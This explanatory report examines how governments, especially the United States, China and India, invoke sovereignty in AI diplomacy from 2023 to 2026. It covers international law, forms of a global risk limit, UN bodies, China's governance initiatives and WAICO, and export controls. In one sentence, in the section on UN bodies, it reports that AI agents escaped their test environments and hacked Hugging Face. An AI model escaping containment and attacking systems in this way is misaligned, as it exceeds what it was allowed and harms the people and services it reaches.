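# Sovereignty Claims over AI Development in State Diplomacy, 2023–2026

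## What states mean by a sovereign right to develop AI

Between 2023 and 2026, governments argued over whether international rules should limit the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems and who would write those rules. Many appealed to sovereignty, but they did not all mean the same thing by it. On 22 September 2026, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would oppose any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’*. Four days later, in the same debate, India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, said his government believed in "the right of each nation, to shape its eco-system", a right that for him included building its own models and deciding how to deploy them, as NDTV's *Every Nation Has Right To Shape Its AI Ecosystem* reports.

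Trump and Jaishankar were both defending national freedom, but Trump was talking about limits on international bodies, while Jaishankar was talking about what a state may do at home. A government could agree fully with Jaishankar and still sign a treaty against the most dangerous systems, provided the treaty let it build its own models. It could not sign such a treaty and agree with Trump, at least if an international body were to run the treaty. Trump also did not promise India any chips, and a country that makes advanced chips could refuse to export them without contradicting him.

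Arguments of this kind are new at the UN, at least on this scale. Delegations raised AI in 128 of the 194 statements in the 2026 General Debate, compared with five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

### The law behind the word

In international law, sovereignty is a state's supreme authority over its territory and people, together with its independence from other states. In a 1923 case about ships in Germany's Kiel Canal, the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, said that a state exercises its sovereignty when it promises by treaty to do something or to refrain from it. A government that rejects an AI treaty on grounds of sovereignty is therefore making a political choice, since the law would also have let it sign.

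Sovereign equality, set out in Article 2(1) of the UN Charter, is the principle that all member states have equal legal standing, whatever their size or power. Tuvalu and China, for example, each have one vote in the General Assembly. The principle does not entitle states to equal wealth or technology, and the Charter's drafters departed from it by giving the five permanent members of the Security Council, including the United States and China, a veto.

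Domestic jurisdiction covers the matters that a state may settle alone. Article 2(7) of the UN Charter bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state, except where the Security Council takes enforcement measures to keep the peace. The limits of domestic jurisdiction have always been arguable. The Permanent Court of International Justice held in 1923 that they depend on how international relations have developed, and a state that signs a treaty on a subject can no longer tell the other parties that the subject is its business alone. It is an open question whether training an AI system in one country is "essentially" domestic when a failure could harm people in every other country.

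Article 2(7) also restrains only the UN, so it does not stop one state from refusing to trade with another. A separate customary rule against intervention does apply between states, but in 1986 the International Court of Justice declined to treat the American trade embargo on Nicaragua as a breach of it. That ruling weakens the case for a general legal duty to sell chips to other states.

Article 2(7) of the UN Charter, the domestic-jurisdiction rule, came up in the negotiations that produced the UN's AI bodies. *Amendment to draft resolution A/79/L.2* (2024), proposed by Belarus, North Korea, Iran, Nicaragua, Russia and Syria, would have written the rule into the Pact for the Future, a broad declaration on international cooperation. Congo, for the African Group, moved that the Assembly take no action on the amendment. Ultes (2024), in *Vote by UN General Assembly on motion for no action*,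 counts 143 states for that motion and 7 against. The motion was procedural and the rule was already in the Charter, so the vote does not show that 143 governments wanted the UN involved in their domestic affairs.

Developing countries can also cite the Declaration on the Right to Development, which the General Assembly adopted in 1986 with only the United States voting against. It describes development as a human right of every person and of all peoples, and says states have a right and a duty to make their own national development policies. The Declaration is not a treaty, and its drafters did not have AI in mind. India promises to raise the right to development at the current Assembly session in *India's Priorities Paper for 81st UNGA*, published by its Permanent Mission to the UN, but lists it under human rights, separately from AI.

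No treaty names a right to develop AI, so a government that asserts one has to derive it from more general sources. The broadest is the principle from the 1927 *Lotus* case that a state may do whatever no rule forbids. The Permanent Court of International Justice refused in that case to presume restrictions on a state's independence. This makes AI development lawful by default, but the right is weak because it lasts only until the state accepts a rule against it. The 1986 Declaration on the Right to Development adds a state's claim to choose its own development policy. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which is binding, recognises everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress, but that right belongs to people, not to governments.

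The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) explicitly recognizes its parties' "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. As conditions of that right, states without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and accept inspections. No treaty sets out a comparable right or comparable conditions for developing AI.

States also have a duty that weighs against this right. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. A government that feared another country's AI systems could invoke this duty, though it would struggle to win before any harm had occurred.

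### Four kinds of claim

Officials who invoke sovereignty over AI tend to make one or more of four claims. The categories and labels are this report's own, and governments do not use them.

A non-interference claim is a state's claim that no outside body may limit its AI development. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made this claim at the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* quotes him as saying, "A prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator".

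An access claim is a state's claim that others must not block it from chips, models or knowledge. States usually direct it at another government or a company, and only indirectly at an international body. Renata Dwan, who was on the team that negotiated the UN's Global Digital Compact, told Mark Leon Goldberg on the podcast *Global Dispatches* that developing countries had asked whether the talk of AI safety was a way to prevent access. Some, she said, suspected a new version of the nuclear non-proliferation regime. This is one negotiator's recollection, but it explains why a proposal that sounds like caution in Washington or London can sound like exclusion elsewhere.

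A state making a control claim asserts that it may decide for itself how to govern AI on its territory and which suppliers to use. Jaishankar's sentence is a control claim. So is the complaint by Malaysia's foreign minister, Mohamad Haji Hasan, that the Global South "cannot simply become a destination for data centres" while others make the decisions, as reported in IANS's *India backs sovereign AI models at UN*. Kratsios accepted this claim for every state. He told the Council that Americans' own representatives would regulate for Americans, and added, "You should do the same for your people", as quoted in News' *US totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence* (2026).

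A participation claim is a state's claim to a part in making any AI rule that affects it. IANS reports that Prime Minister John Briceño of Belize warned that badly governed AI could leave developing countries dependent on "technologies and rules designed elsewhere", and added that national laws alone could not regulate a technology that crosses every border. He was appealing to sovereignty to argue for more international rule-making. Closing every international forum on AI would give Kratsios most of what he asked for, but it would deny Briceño a say in the rules.

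All four are claims about rights or entitlements. When governments and companies speak of "digital sovereignty" or "AI sovereignty", they usually mean a country's capacity to make decisions about, and to some degree own, the AI systems, data and computing it depends on. A country can have the legal right to build a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose systems of its time, without having any realistic means of building one.

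### What a global risk limit would look like

A global risk limit is any rule that caps or forbids AI development or use above some level of danger and is meant to bind all states developing AI. No such rule exists. Gulf News reports that before the 2026 General Debate, the leaders of more than 20 countries called for binding safety measures on advanced AI, but the United States and China did not sign. During the debate, Germany's foreign minister, Johann Wadephul, asked governments to agree on common safety requirements for the most capable models. Neither appeal settles what form a limit should take, and the possible forms would require quite different things of a state.

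The most familiar restriction on AI is a ban on specified uses, in which states agree that nobody will use AI for a named purpose and leave the technology otherwise alone. Talks on autonomous weapons, which began in Geneva in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, aim at roughly this kind of ban but have not yet produced a treaty. A use ban requires few new institutions, but it does not address systems that are dangerous even when nobody deliberately misuses them.

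A capability threshold ties the rule to what a system can do. States would agree on a test, such as whether a model can break into well-defended computer networks without human help, and a developer whose model passed would have to stop or add safeguards. The rule's effectiveness then depends on the test. A poor one will miss dangerous abilities, and the developer's home state has an interest in how strictly its own evaluators apply the test.

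Caps on computing avoid that problem by limiting an input. The computing used to train a model equals the number of chips, times the useful operations each performs per second, times the length of the run in seconds. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 useful operations per second for 100 days, perform about 8.6 × 10^25 operations. European Union law already presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties for its developer, but the law does not limit how much computing a developer may use. Because better methods get more capability from the same computing, states would have to keep revising a cap. A cap on pace limits how fast the frontier moves, for instance by restricting how much more computing each generation of models may use than the one before. This is one way to carry out what advocates call pacing,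 which means deliberately slowing frontier AI so that safety work can keep up.

A licensing or inspection body could enforce any of these rules. Under licensing, a developer needs permission before training or releasing a system above a set level. Under inspection, outsiders check what a state has declared, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with nuclear material. Of all the forms, such a body comes closest to what Kratsios called a global regulator, because foreign officials would have some authority over work inside a country's borders.

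The most abstract form is a numerical ceiling on the probability of catastrophe. Aviation regulators already expect airliner makers to show that a failure that would destroy the aircraft is extremely improbable, on the order of one in a billion per flight hour. For AI, if the chance of catastrophe is p in each year and the years are independent, the chance over n years is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A ceiling of one in a thousand per year would therefore allow a cumulative chance of nearly 5% over fifty years. The ceiling would also have to cover all developers together. Ten developers sharing it equally would each get about one in ten thousand per year, and an eleventh could enter only if the others gave up part of their shares. States would soon be arguing over whether to divide a global ceiling according to sovereign equality or existing capacity. Aviation regulators also have long records of how parts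 fail, and nobody has anything comparable for AI catastrophes.

### The UN bodies

The UN's AI institutions cannot impose any of these limits. They originate in the Global Digital Compact, which governments adopted by consensus on 22 September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future, after setting aside a Russian-backed amendment. The United Nations' *Pact for the Future, Global Digital Compact and Declaration on Future Generations* bases cooperation under the Compact on international law, including the UN Charter, and limits it to the non-military domain. In paragraph 56 of the Compact, reproduced in ITU's *Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity*, governments committed to creating a scientific panel on AI and starting a global dialogue on AI governance.

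The General Assembly did both on 26 August 2025 in resolution 79/325, published in full as *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). According to its meeting record, the Assembly acted without a vote, which means only that no government insisted on one.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes them after an open call and the Assembly appoints them, with no more than two from any one country or institution. One of the two co-chairs must come from a developing country. The Panel's main task is to summarize existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts each year. The Assembly required these summaries to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the Panel can describe a danger to governments but not tell them how to respond. The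 Panel launched a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, according to Onmanorama (2026). In September it described how AI agents built by OpenAI had escaped their test environments and hacked the software platform Hugging Face in July, the Center on International Cooperation reports.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is the political half. Governments and other participants meet for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York, to discuss safe and trustworthy systems, gaps in capacity, human rights, human oversight, open-source models and the compatibility of national approaches. The co-chairs then write a non-binding summary. The UN makes the participation claim itself in *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, which promotes the forum on the ground that "every country has a seat at the table". The UN launched the Dialogue at meetings in New York in late September 2025 (Klare,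 2025, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*), and the first full session followed in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026.

More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states took part in the Geneva session. In *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Yohannes Eneyew Ayalew and two co-authors found that delegations disagreed even on whether human rights belonged in the discussion, and offered little on which forum should keep AI development from threatening peace and security. Universal access to AI technology, however, was a recurring theme. On their reading, the claim to access provided what common ground there was, which fits Dwan's recollection of the Compact talks.

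The Security Council is the only UN organ that could in principle order states to accept a limit, and either Washington or Beijing could veto the order. It held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI on 23 September 2026, where Kratsios gave his speech. The Dialogue next meets in New York in May 2027. Its co-chairs must consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance, for a review of the Compact at the Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. The Assembly may also use the review to decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue on their present terms.

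## China's Global AI Governance Initiative and its language of sovereign equality

China's government settled its wording on AI and sovereignty almost three years before the Security Council meeting of September 2026. On 18 October 2023, President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in Beijing at a forum for countries in the Belt and Road programme, through which China finances and builds infrastructure abroad. The Initiative, a declaration of about two pages, is still China's reference text. UNCTAD's *Contribution by China* (2025) shows that China submitted it again in November 2025, to a UN commission on science and technology.

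China also took the text to the UN at once. Its ambassador, Zhang (2023), asked the Secretary-General in *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* to circulate it to all members, and the UN issued it a week later as General Assembly document A/78/565. Any member state can request this and nobody votes on the result, so circulation gave the Initiative an audience but no legal force. Zhang filed it under agenda items on technology and development, as well as cyber security, cybercrime and the Biological Weapons Convention.

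### The chip rules of 2022 and 2023

The Initiative came out during a dispute over chips. On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to export the most powerful AI chips, and much of the equipment for making advanced chips, to China. It argued that China was using such chips for weapons and human rights abuses. The rule covered chips that had a processing score of at least 4,800 (trillions of operations per second times the length in bits of the numbers processed) and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both thresholds. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers the A800, which calculated just as fast but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second, and so needed no licence.

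The Department closed this gap on 17 October 2023, one day before Xi's speech, by dropping the data-exchange test. The A800 performs about 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 4,992 (312 × 16), so the new rule covered it. The Department also added a test of processing power per square millimetre of chip, which made it harder for buyers to assemble the same power from smaller chips. It extended the licence requirement to more than 40 other countries because it feared that Chinese firms would buy through them. Two of those countries, Kazakhstan and Laos, later became founding members of the AI organisation that China set up in Shanghai.

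China was presumably responding to the 2022 rule and not to the previous day's update, since governments need more than a day to draft a text like the Initiative. But the update had given some countries in Xi's audience a new complaint of their own.

### The text, clause by clause

The English version of the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has a preamble and eleven unnumbered clauses. The word "sovereignty" occurs only in the second clause, which says that anyone who supplies AI products or services abroad should "respect other countries' national sovereignty and strictly abide by their laws". This is a control claim, although China words it as a duty of the seller rather than a right of the buyer. An American company that offered a chatbot in Vietnam would have to follow Vietnamese law, and a Chinese company in Germany would have to follow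 German law.

In the same clause, China opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation, or intervene in other countries' "internal affairs, social systems and social order". Sovereignty is the reason for this restriction on how states may use AI. The restriction is very broad and would clearly cover a foreign campaign of fake accounts posting machine-written text, but a government that censors its press could also try to apply it to a foreign chatbot that accurately answers questions about a protest.

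Diplomats quote the fourth clause most. In it, China claims equal rights to develop and use AI for every state, whatever its "size, strength, or social system". The UN General Assembly similarly affirmed in its 1970 Declaration on Friendly Relations that states are equal whatever their economic, social or political differences. However, the Assembly gave states equal duties as well as equal rights, while China mentions only rights in this clause.

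An equal right to develop AI differs from a non-interference claim because it allows limits that apply equally to every state. If a treaty capped the computing power that any developer in any country could use, every state's right would shrink by the same amount. The clause is a much better argument against a treaty modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gives different states different duties, than against a uniform cap. China could therefore sign a uniform cap without contradicting its own text, but it could not easily accept a rule that let existing leaders continue and stopped everyone else.

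The rest of the fourth clause is a claim about access to AI. China opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to obstruct other countries' AI development, and disrupting the supply chain through monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures", the usual UN phrase for sanctions that a state imposes without the Security Council. The clause names no country, but the United States was the only one with large-scale chip controls, and it had persuaded the Netherlands and Japan to restrict chip-making equipment as well. China also calls on countries to share AI knowledge and release AI technology on open-source terms.

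The ninth clause, on how states should make rules, combines a claim to participation ("wide participation and consensus-based decision-making") with a claim to control ("full respect for differences in policies and practices among countries"). Together they make strict rules hard to agree on. In UN practice, consensus means that no government objects, so a single unwilling state could hold up a limit on frontier AI, and any state could argue that its own practice was different. China also asks for a "gradual approach", so a government could use the clause to delay a global risk limit for years without rejecting the idea.

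In the last clause, China asks for more say for developing countries and for "equal rights, equal opportunities, and equal rules for all countries". It also supports discussions within the UN framework on setting up "an international institution to govern AI". These are claims to participation, and they assume there will be rules and a body to run them. None of the eleven clauses makes the non-interference claim that Kratsios made in 2026.

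Two clauses suggest limits on AI. China calls in the fifth for a risk-based system of testing and assessment, and asks developers to make sure that AI "always remains under human control" and that others can review, monitor and trace it. In the third, it asks all countries, "especially major countries", to be prudent about military AI, the only place where China gives stronger states a heavier duty. Neither clause would stop any state or developer. China does not say who would run the tests, and it sets no level of danger at which a developer would have to halt. National regulators could carry out the fifth clause without international inspectors. The remaining clauses cover human welfare, privacy, discrimination, ethics, and the use of AI tools to govern AI, and make no claim about sovereignty.

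China's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), issued on the day of the speech, lists opposition to exclusive groups, risk-based testing, respect for national policies and a UN institution as core components. The list omits the clause on sovereignty and suppliers. In 2023, then, China was mainly arguing for equality among states, and it used the word sovereignty sparingly.

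### Resolution 78/311 and the Action Plan

China first turned part of the Initiative into a UN decision on 1 July 2024, when the General Assembly adopted resolution 78/311, on international cooperation to build AI capacity, without a vote. More than 140 countries co-sponsored the resolution, and the United States supported it. It covers only non-military AI, and calls for richer countries to help poorer ones with skills, infrastructure and knowledge, and for a fair, open and non-discriminatory business environment for AI.

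That last phrase is what remained of China's attack on exclusive groups and coercive measures, reworded so that Washington could support it. The two governments interpreted it differently. On the day of the vote, reporters asked Fu Cong, Zhang's successor as ambassador, about American plans to restrict investment in Chinese AI, and he called on Washington to reverse them. The resolution shows that China could get nearly universal support for the part of its position about development, but it does not show support for China's view of export controls.

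A year later, on 26 July 2025, the organisers of the World AI Conference in Shanghai issued the Global AI Governance Action Plan. Most of its thirteen points set out practical work on computing infrastructure, data, energy, standards, open-source communities and training. Respect for sovereignty is now one of the guiding principles at the top of the plan and no longer just a duty of suppliers. The plan replaces the earlier open opposition to exclusive groups with a milder call to lower technical barriers. The passages on safety are longer than in 2023 and propose sharing information about threats and working jointly on emergency response, but they still include no threshold.

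Premier Li Qiang used sharper wording in his speech opening the same conference. He complained of chip shortages and restrictions on the exchange of talent, and warned that AI could become exclusive to a few countries and companies. Just Security, an American law and policy journal, notes that the plan came from the conference and not directly from the government, but treats it as evidence of China's wider strategy, in which the language of multilateralism had "crystallized in direct opposition to U.S. export controls".

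### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Li also proposed a new international body that day, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China described it as a supplement to the UN. It also stressed respect for national sovereignty and equality, with each member developing AI in line with its own circumstances, according to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* (2025). The proposal did not win formal approval in 2025, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Xi promoted it to Asia-Pacific leaders that November, and Vladimir Putin backed it in talks with Xi in February 2026, according to Interfax's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в сфере ИИ* (2026).

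On 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement founding WAICO. The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and has its seat in Shanghai, according to the summary in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026) lists Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon among the founders. The Business Times' *Waico* notes that no G7 or European Union country signed. Eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

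By November 2026 the organisation had 38 founding members, according to China's Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, cited in La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2026). China was the first country to ratify the agreement, as Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) reported on 9 November. Russia's government accepted it nine days later, according to Vesti.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026). It is less clear whether the agreement is in force. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) says both the agreement and Russia's decree take effect on 26 November, but it may have confused the two.

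The members have nonetheless held a first summit in Beijing. An Iranian diplomat there asked for fair and affordable access to computing power and models for all countries, and criticised "unilateral coercive measures", according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. China used the same phrase in 2023, and Iran has its own reasons to repeat it because it is under heavy American sanctions.

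In the 2023 Initiative, China supported discussions about a body within the UN framework, but WAICO, the body it founded, is outside the UN system. China hosts WAICO and keeps its treaty documents, so it has a larger role than any other member in an organisation whose theme is equality. China replies that membership is open. Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, invited the United States to join, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*. On 31 July Fu Cong briefed more than 70 countries and organisations at the UN and promised to keep working through it, as 24 Chasa's *Китай проведе брифинг в ООН по Световната конференция за ИИ* (2026) reports.

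WAICO can do little about AI's dangers so far. Interfax reports that the Russian government lists its main functions as aligning technical standards, making systems interoperable and encouraging open-source software. The list does not include the power to inspect laboratories or stop training runs. The Business Times argues that WAICO could shape how the world uses AI without formal authority, and shared standards are a plausible way to do that. A country that builds its public services on Chinese standards will find Chinese products easier to buy, which would affect trade much more than frontier risk.

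### What changed in the wording in 2026

The word "sovereignty" became more prominent in Chinese statements abroad during 2026. At the AI summit in New Delhi in February, Vice Minister Chen Jiachang promoted the Initiative as a model of governance that respects national sovereignty, according to CGTN (2026), the state broadcaster's English channel. On 6 July, at the UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva, Ambassador Jia Guide defined digital sovereignty as a country's right to choose AI products for itself "without being coerced into taking sides", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (*China’s Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva*, 2026).

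Jia's definition is a control claim, narrower and more commercial than the Initiative. In 2023 China spoke of a right to develop AI and of the seller's duty to obey local law, whereas Jia spoke of the buyer's right to choose a seller. The change fits China's market position, because by 2026 its companies had models to export and feared that American pressure on their customers would get in the way. A country could have full sovereignty in Jia's sense without building any AI itself. His definition also has no bearing on a global risk limit, since a state can choose freely among products that all meet the same safety rule.

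Eleven days later China chaired a high-level meeting at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The *Chair’s Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), reproduced by the Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone, repeats the Initiative's phrase "equal rights, opportunities and rules for all countries" in expressing support for the UN's new Panel and Dialogue. Its fifteen points do not mention sovereignty, exclusive groups, monopolies or coercive measures. China asks for fair competition among companies from all countries and for stable supply chains, rather than attacking barriers. The last point still includes respect for different social systems, but as a matter of culture.

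The same document contains more language about risk than the 2023 text, which does not mention frontier models or AI agents. China repeats that AI must remain under human control, and adds that upgrades to frontier models threaten critical infrastructure in finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport. It therefore asks leading companies to proceed prudently, build in guardrails and "guard against the systemic risks caused by AI". China also wants clear limits on the authority of AI agents, and emergency mechanisms "on a global scale" against misuse by terrorists and criminals. The provisions for companies are still requests, with no test or penalty, and a chair can issue such a statement without the delegations' agreement.

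In an article for the state news agency Xinhua, Yao Xu of Fudan University describes the fifteen points as a new framework that balances development with security, according to a summary in the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *New Coordinates for Global AI Governance, Read Through a Single Statement* (2026). He is right about the range of subjects, but the claim of balance has little support, because there are concrete programmes for development and almost none for security. Caixin Global reports that Xi pledged 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, cooperation centres with regional blocs, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries at the conference.

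One week after the Shanghai meeting opened, China hosted an AI forum of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation group (APEC), which includes the United States. The forum produced APEC's *Statement on Promoting AI Development in the Asia-Pacific Region* (2026). In its passages on innovation, members welcome market-oriented policies and encourage support for open-source models with strong safeguards, which is far from the language of monopolies and coercion.

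China repeated the accusations at the Security Council on 23 September. According to dpa-AFX, Fu Cong attacked attempts by "certain major Powers" to keep their technological edge through monopoly in pursuit of "digital hegemony", and he rejected an "us-versus-them clique" that would force other countries to use its technology over China's. China therefore still opposed exclusive groups, although it had left that complaint out in Shanghai. It probably adjusts its wording to the forum, making the complaint in full when it answers Washington in public and softening it when it wants many signatures. According to the agency, Fu proposed cooperation, open-source systems, and regulation and public oversight of technology companies, none of which would cap what a developer may build.

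### Export controls, human rights and the purpose of the language

Good evidence supports the suspicion that this language mainly serves to oppose export controls. In November 2022, five weeks after the first chip rule, China sent the UN a position paper on AI ethics opposing exclusive groups and the malicious obstruction of other countries' technology. The Initiative repeated this complaint. Fu raised American restrictions on the day China won resolution 78/311. In July 2026, La Verità reports, Xi criticised limits on exports of advanced semiconductors. He also warned against stretching the concept of national security, which The Business Times interprets as a rebuke to American policy.

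Some of the vocabulary, however, is much older than the chip rules. The Initiative's phrase "mutual respect, equality, and mutual benefit" comes from the Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence, which China and India agreed in 1954. At a 2015 conference in Wuzhen, Xi defended "cyber sovereignty", each country's right to choose how it develops and regulates the internet. In December 2021, ten months before the first chip rule, China sponsored a General Assembly resolution against undue restrictions on technology exports to developing countries. The chip controls did give China a strong reason to use this wording more.

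In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200, a much more powerful chip than the A800, to approved Chinese customers. Chinese officials did not tone down their complaints in 2026, which suggests that chips are not their only motive. This evidence is imperfect, because China could still complain that Washington kept Nvidia's newest chips off limits.

Chinese scholars explain the programme as a response to inequality. Wang Yexu and Jiang Junji, in a paper for the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan, argue that a few countries and companies hold most of the computing power, data, models and influence over standards, while many developing countries lack infrastructure and cannot afford access. The official reason for founding WAICO is the same, and CGTN presents the organisation as an answer to the Global South's call to bridge the digital divide. This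 description of inequality is accurate, and other governments repeat it without prompting from Beijing. It explains China's motives less convincingly, because China is one of the few countries that already have a great deal of computing power and strong models.

The second suspicion concerns human rights. An analysis in the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* holds that China "champions state control using the term 'sovereignty'". The Initiative gives this reading some support. It lists democracy and freedom among humanity's common values and rejects discrimination based on ethnicity or belief, but neither it nor the fifteen points of 2026 contains the phrase "human rights". The Initiative also calls for equal rights whatever a country's social system and for respect for differences in policy. Both principles imply, contrary to foreign critics, that a government's treatment of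 its own people is no ground for restricting its technology.

In October 2019 the United States put 28 Chinese organisations, including the facial-recognition companies SenseTime and Megvii, on its export blacklist over the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. The Commerce Department also cited human rights abuses among its reasons for the 2022 chip rule. China could therefore use the same language of sovereign equality to answer both critics of its human rights record and export controls. Its government rejects the accusations over Xinjiang and argues that each country must follow its own path in human rights, with development first.

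### China's own controls and rules

China's own export controls conflict with its opposition to barriers. On 20 October 2023, two days after Xi's speech, its Commerce Ministry announced that exports of graphite, a battery material, would require licences. It had already imposed the same requirement that summer on gallium and germanium, metals used in chipmaking, and in December 2024 it banned exports of both to the United States. In 2020 it had added recommendation algorithms to its list of restricted technologies, which gave Beijing a say over any sale of TikTok.

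On 9 October 2025, China announced its closest parallel to the American chip rules. Foreign companies would need China's permission to export some products containing very small amounts of Chinese rare earths, and China would review case by case any use in advanced chips or in AI research with potential military uses. It suspended these rules for a year after Xi and Trump met at the end of that month. China defends the rules by saying that licensing is not a ban, that it approves civilian uses, and that it acts lawfully to protect its security. American officials say much the same about their chip rules. In practice, China acts as though a state may withhold access to technology for security reasons, but objects when another state does so to China.

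The record on openness is more consistent. Chinese companies have released many of their strongest models for anyone to download, in line with the Initiative's appeal for open-source terms. Caixin Global reports that Secretary-General António Guterres praised this in Shanghai. China has also used its freedom to choose suppliers against American ones. On 31 July 2025, five days after the Action Plan, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market and that Washington had just cleared for sale again. The summons makes more sense if China wants to decide for itself whose chips to use than if it only wants American chips. Jia later defined digital sovereignty in similar terms.

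China regulates AI at home more closely than the Initiative asks any country to. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023, require companies to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid them to generate content that incites people to subvert state power. Services that can influence public opinion need a security assessment, and regulators may have foreign services blocked if they break the rules. A technical standard from February 2024 calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and a pass rate of at least 90%. Its list of risks begins with violations of core socialist values.

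These rules support the critics, because a government that uses AI regulation to control political speech at home benefits from a principle that forbids outsiders to object. They also make the Initiative's clause on testing more credible, because China checks models before release and can stop a company from launching one. But the checks are mostly about content, and the measures exempt research and development that does not serve the public in China. A Chinese laboratory could therefore train a far more capable model for internal use without being subject to them. China's main rules on generative AI thus lack the kind of limit on frontier development that would have to be central to a global limit.

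## The United States at the Paris summit and at the United Nations

The United States drafted the General Assembly's first resolution on AI. The Assembly adopted resolution 78/265, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems, by consensus on 21 March 2024, a little over three months before it adopted China's text on capacity building. More than 120 countries, including China, co-sponsored the American resolution. Linda Thomas-Greenfield, the American ambassador at the time, said the members had chosen to govern AI rather than let it govern them.

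In the resolution, the Assembly asks governments not to use AI systems that they cannot operate in compliance with human rights law. It also encourages national safeguards and regulation, and asks richer countries to help poorer ones benefit from AI. The text excludes military AI, creates no institution and is not legally binding, so the United States took on no legal obligations by sponsoring it. Washington did, however, accept the UN as a proper place to work out common principles.

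The Biden administration held to that view for the rest of the year. In September 2024 it joined the consensus on the Global Digital Compact, and so agreed to create the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. In December, Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired a Security Council briefing on AI, which the United Nations listed as a "signature event" of the American presidency of the Council. In *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*, Britain's deputy ambassador, James Kariuki, thanked Blinken for American leadership in AI governance and cited the Assembly resolution as an example. Less than two months later, Trump was back in office and his vice president, JD Vance, spoke at the Paris summit.

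### Vance's speech in Paris

France and India co-chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. It was the third in a series that began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England, where the United States and 27 other countries signed a declaration that AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. US Vice President JD Vance told the audience that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not "AI safety", according to the law firm Mintz's summary, *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025).

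Vance argued that leaders usually meet new technology with too much caution, and that AI called for the opposite. He said excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", and cited the European Union's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, as an example of burdensome regulation. He was also suspicious of large companies that ask for safety rules, which may protect them from smaller competitors.

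The rest of Vance's argument was about the American lead in AI. He promised that companies would build the most powerful AI systems in the United States, with American chips, and that his government would protect the technology from theft. He said allies could share in it, but warned them that cheap technology from authoritarian governments would give those governments a hold on their information infrastructure. He also promised that AI would be free from ideological bias and would create jobs, two priorities aimed mostly at American voters.

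Very little of this is an argument from sovereignty. None of the four priorities Mintz lists (American leadership, light regulation, freedom from bias, jobs) depends on a state's right to decide for itself. Vance did object to foreign governments tightening their rules on American technology companies, and said the United States would not accept it. But the EU is governing its own territory when it applies its platform law to an American company's services in Europe, so Vance was objecting to another government's control claim.

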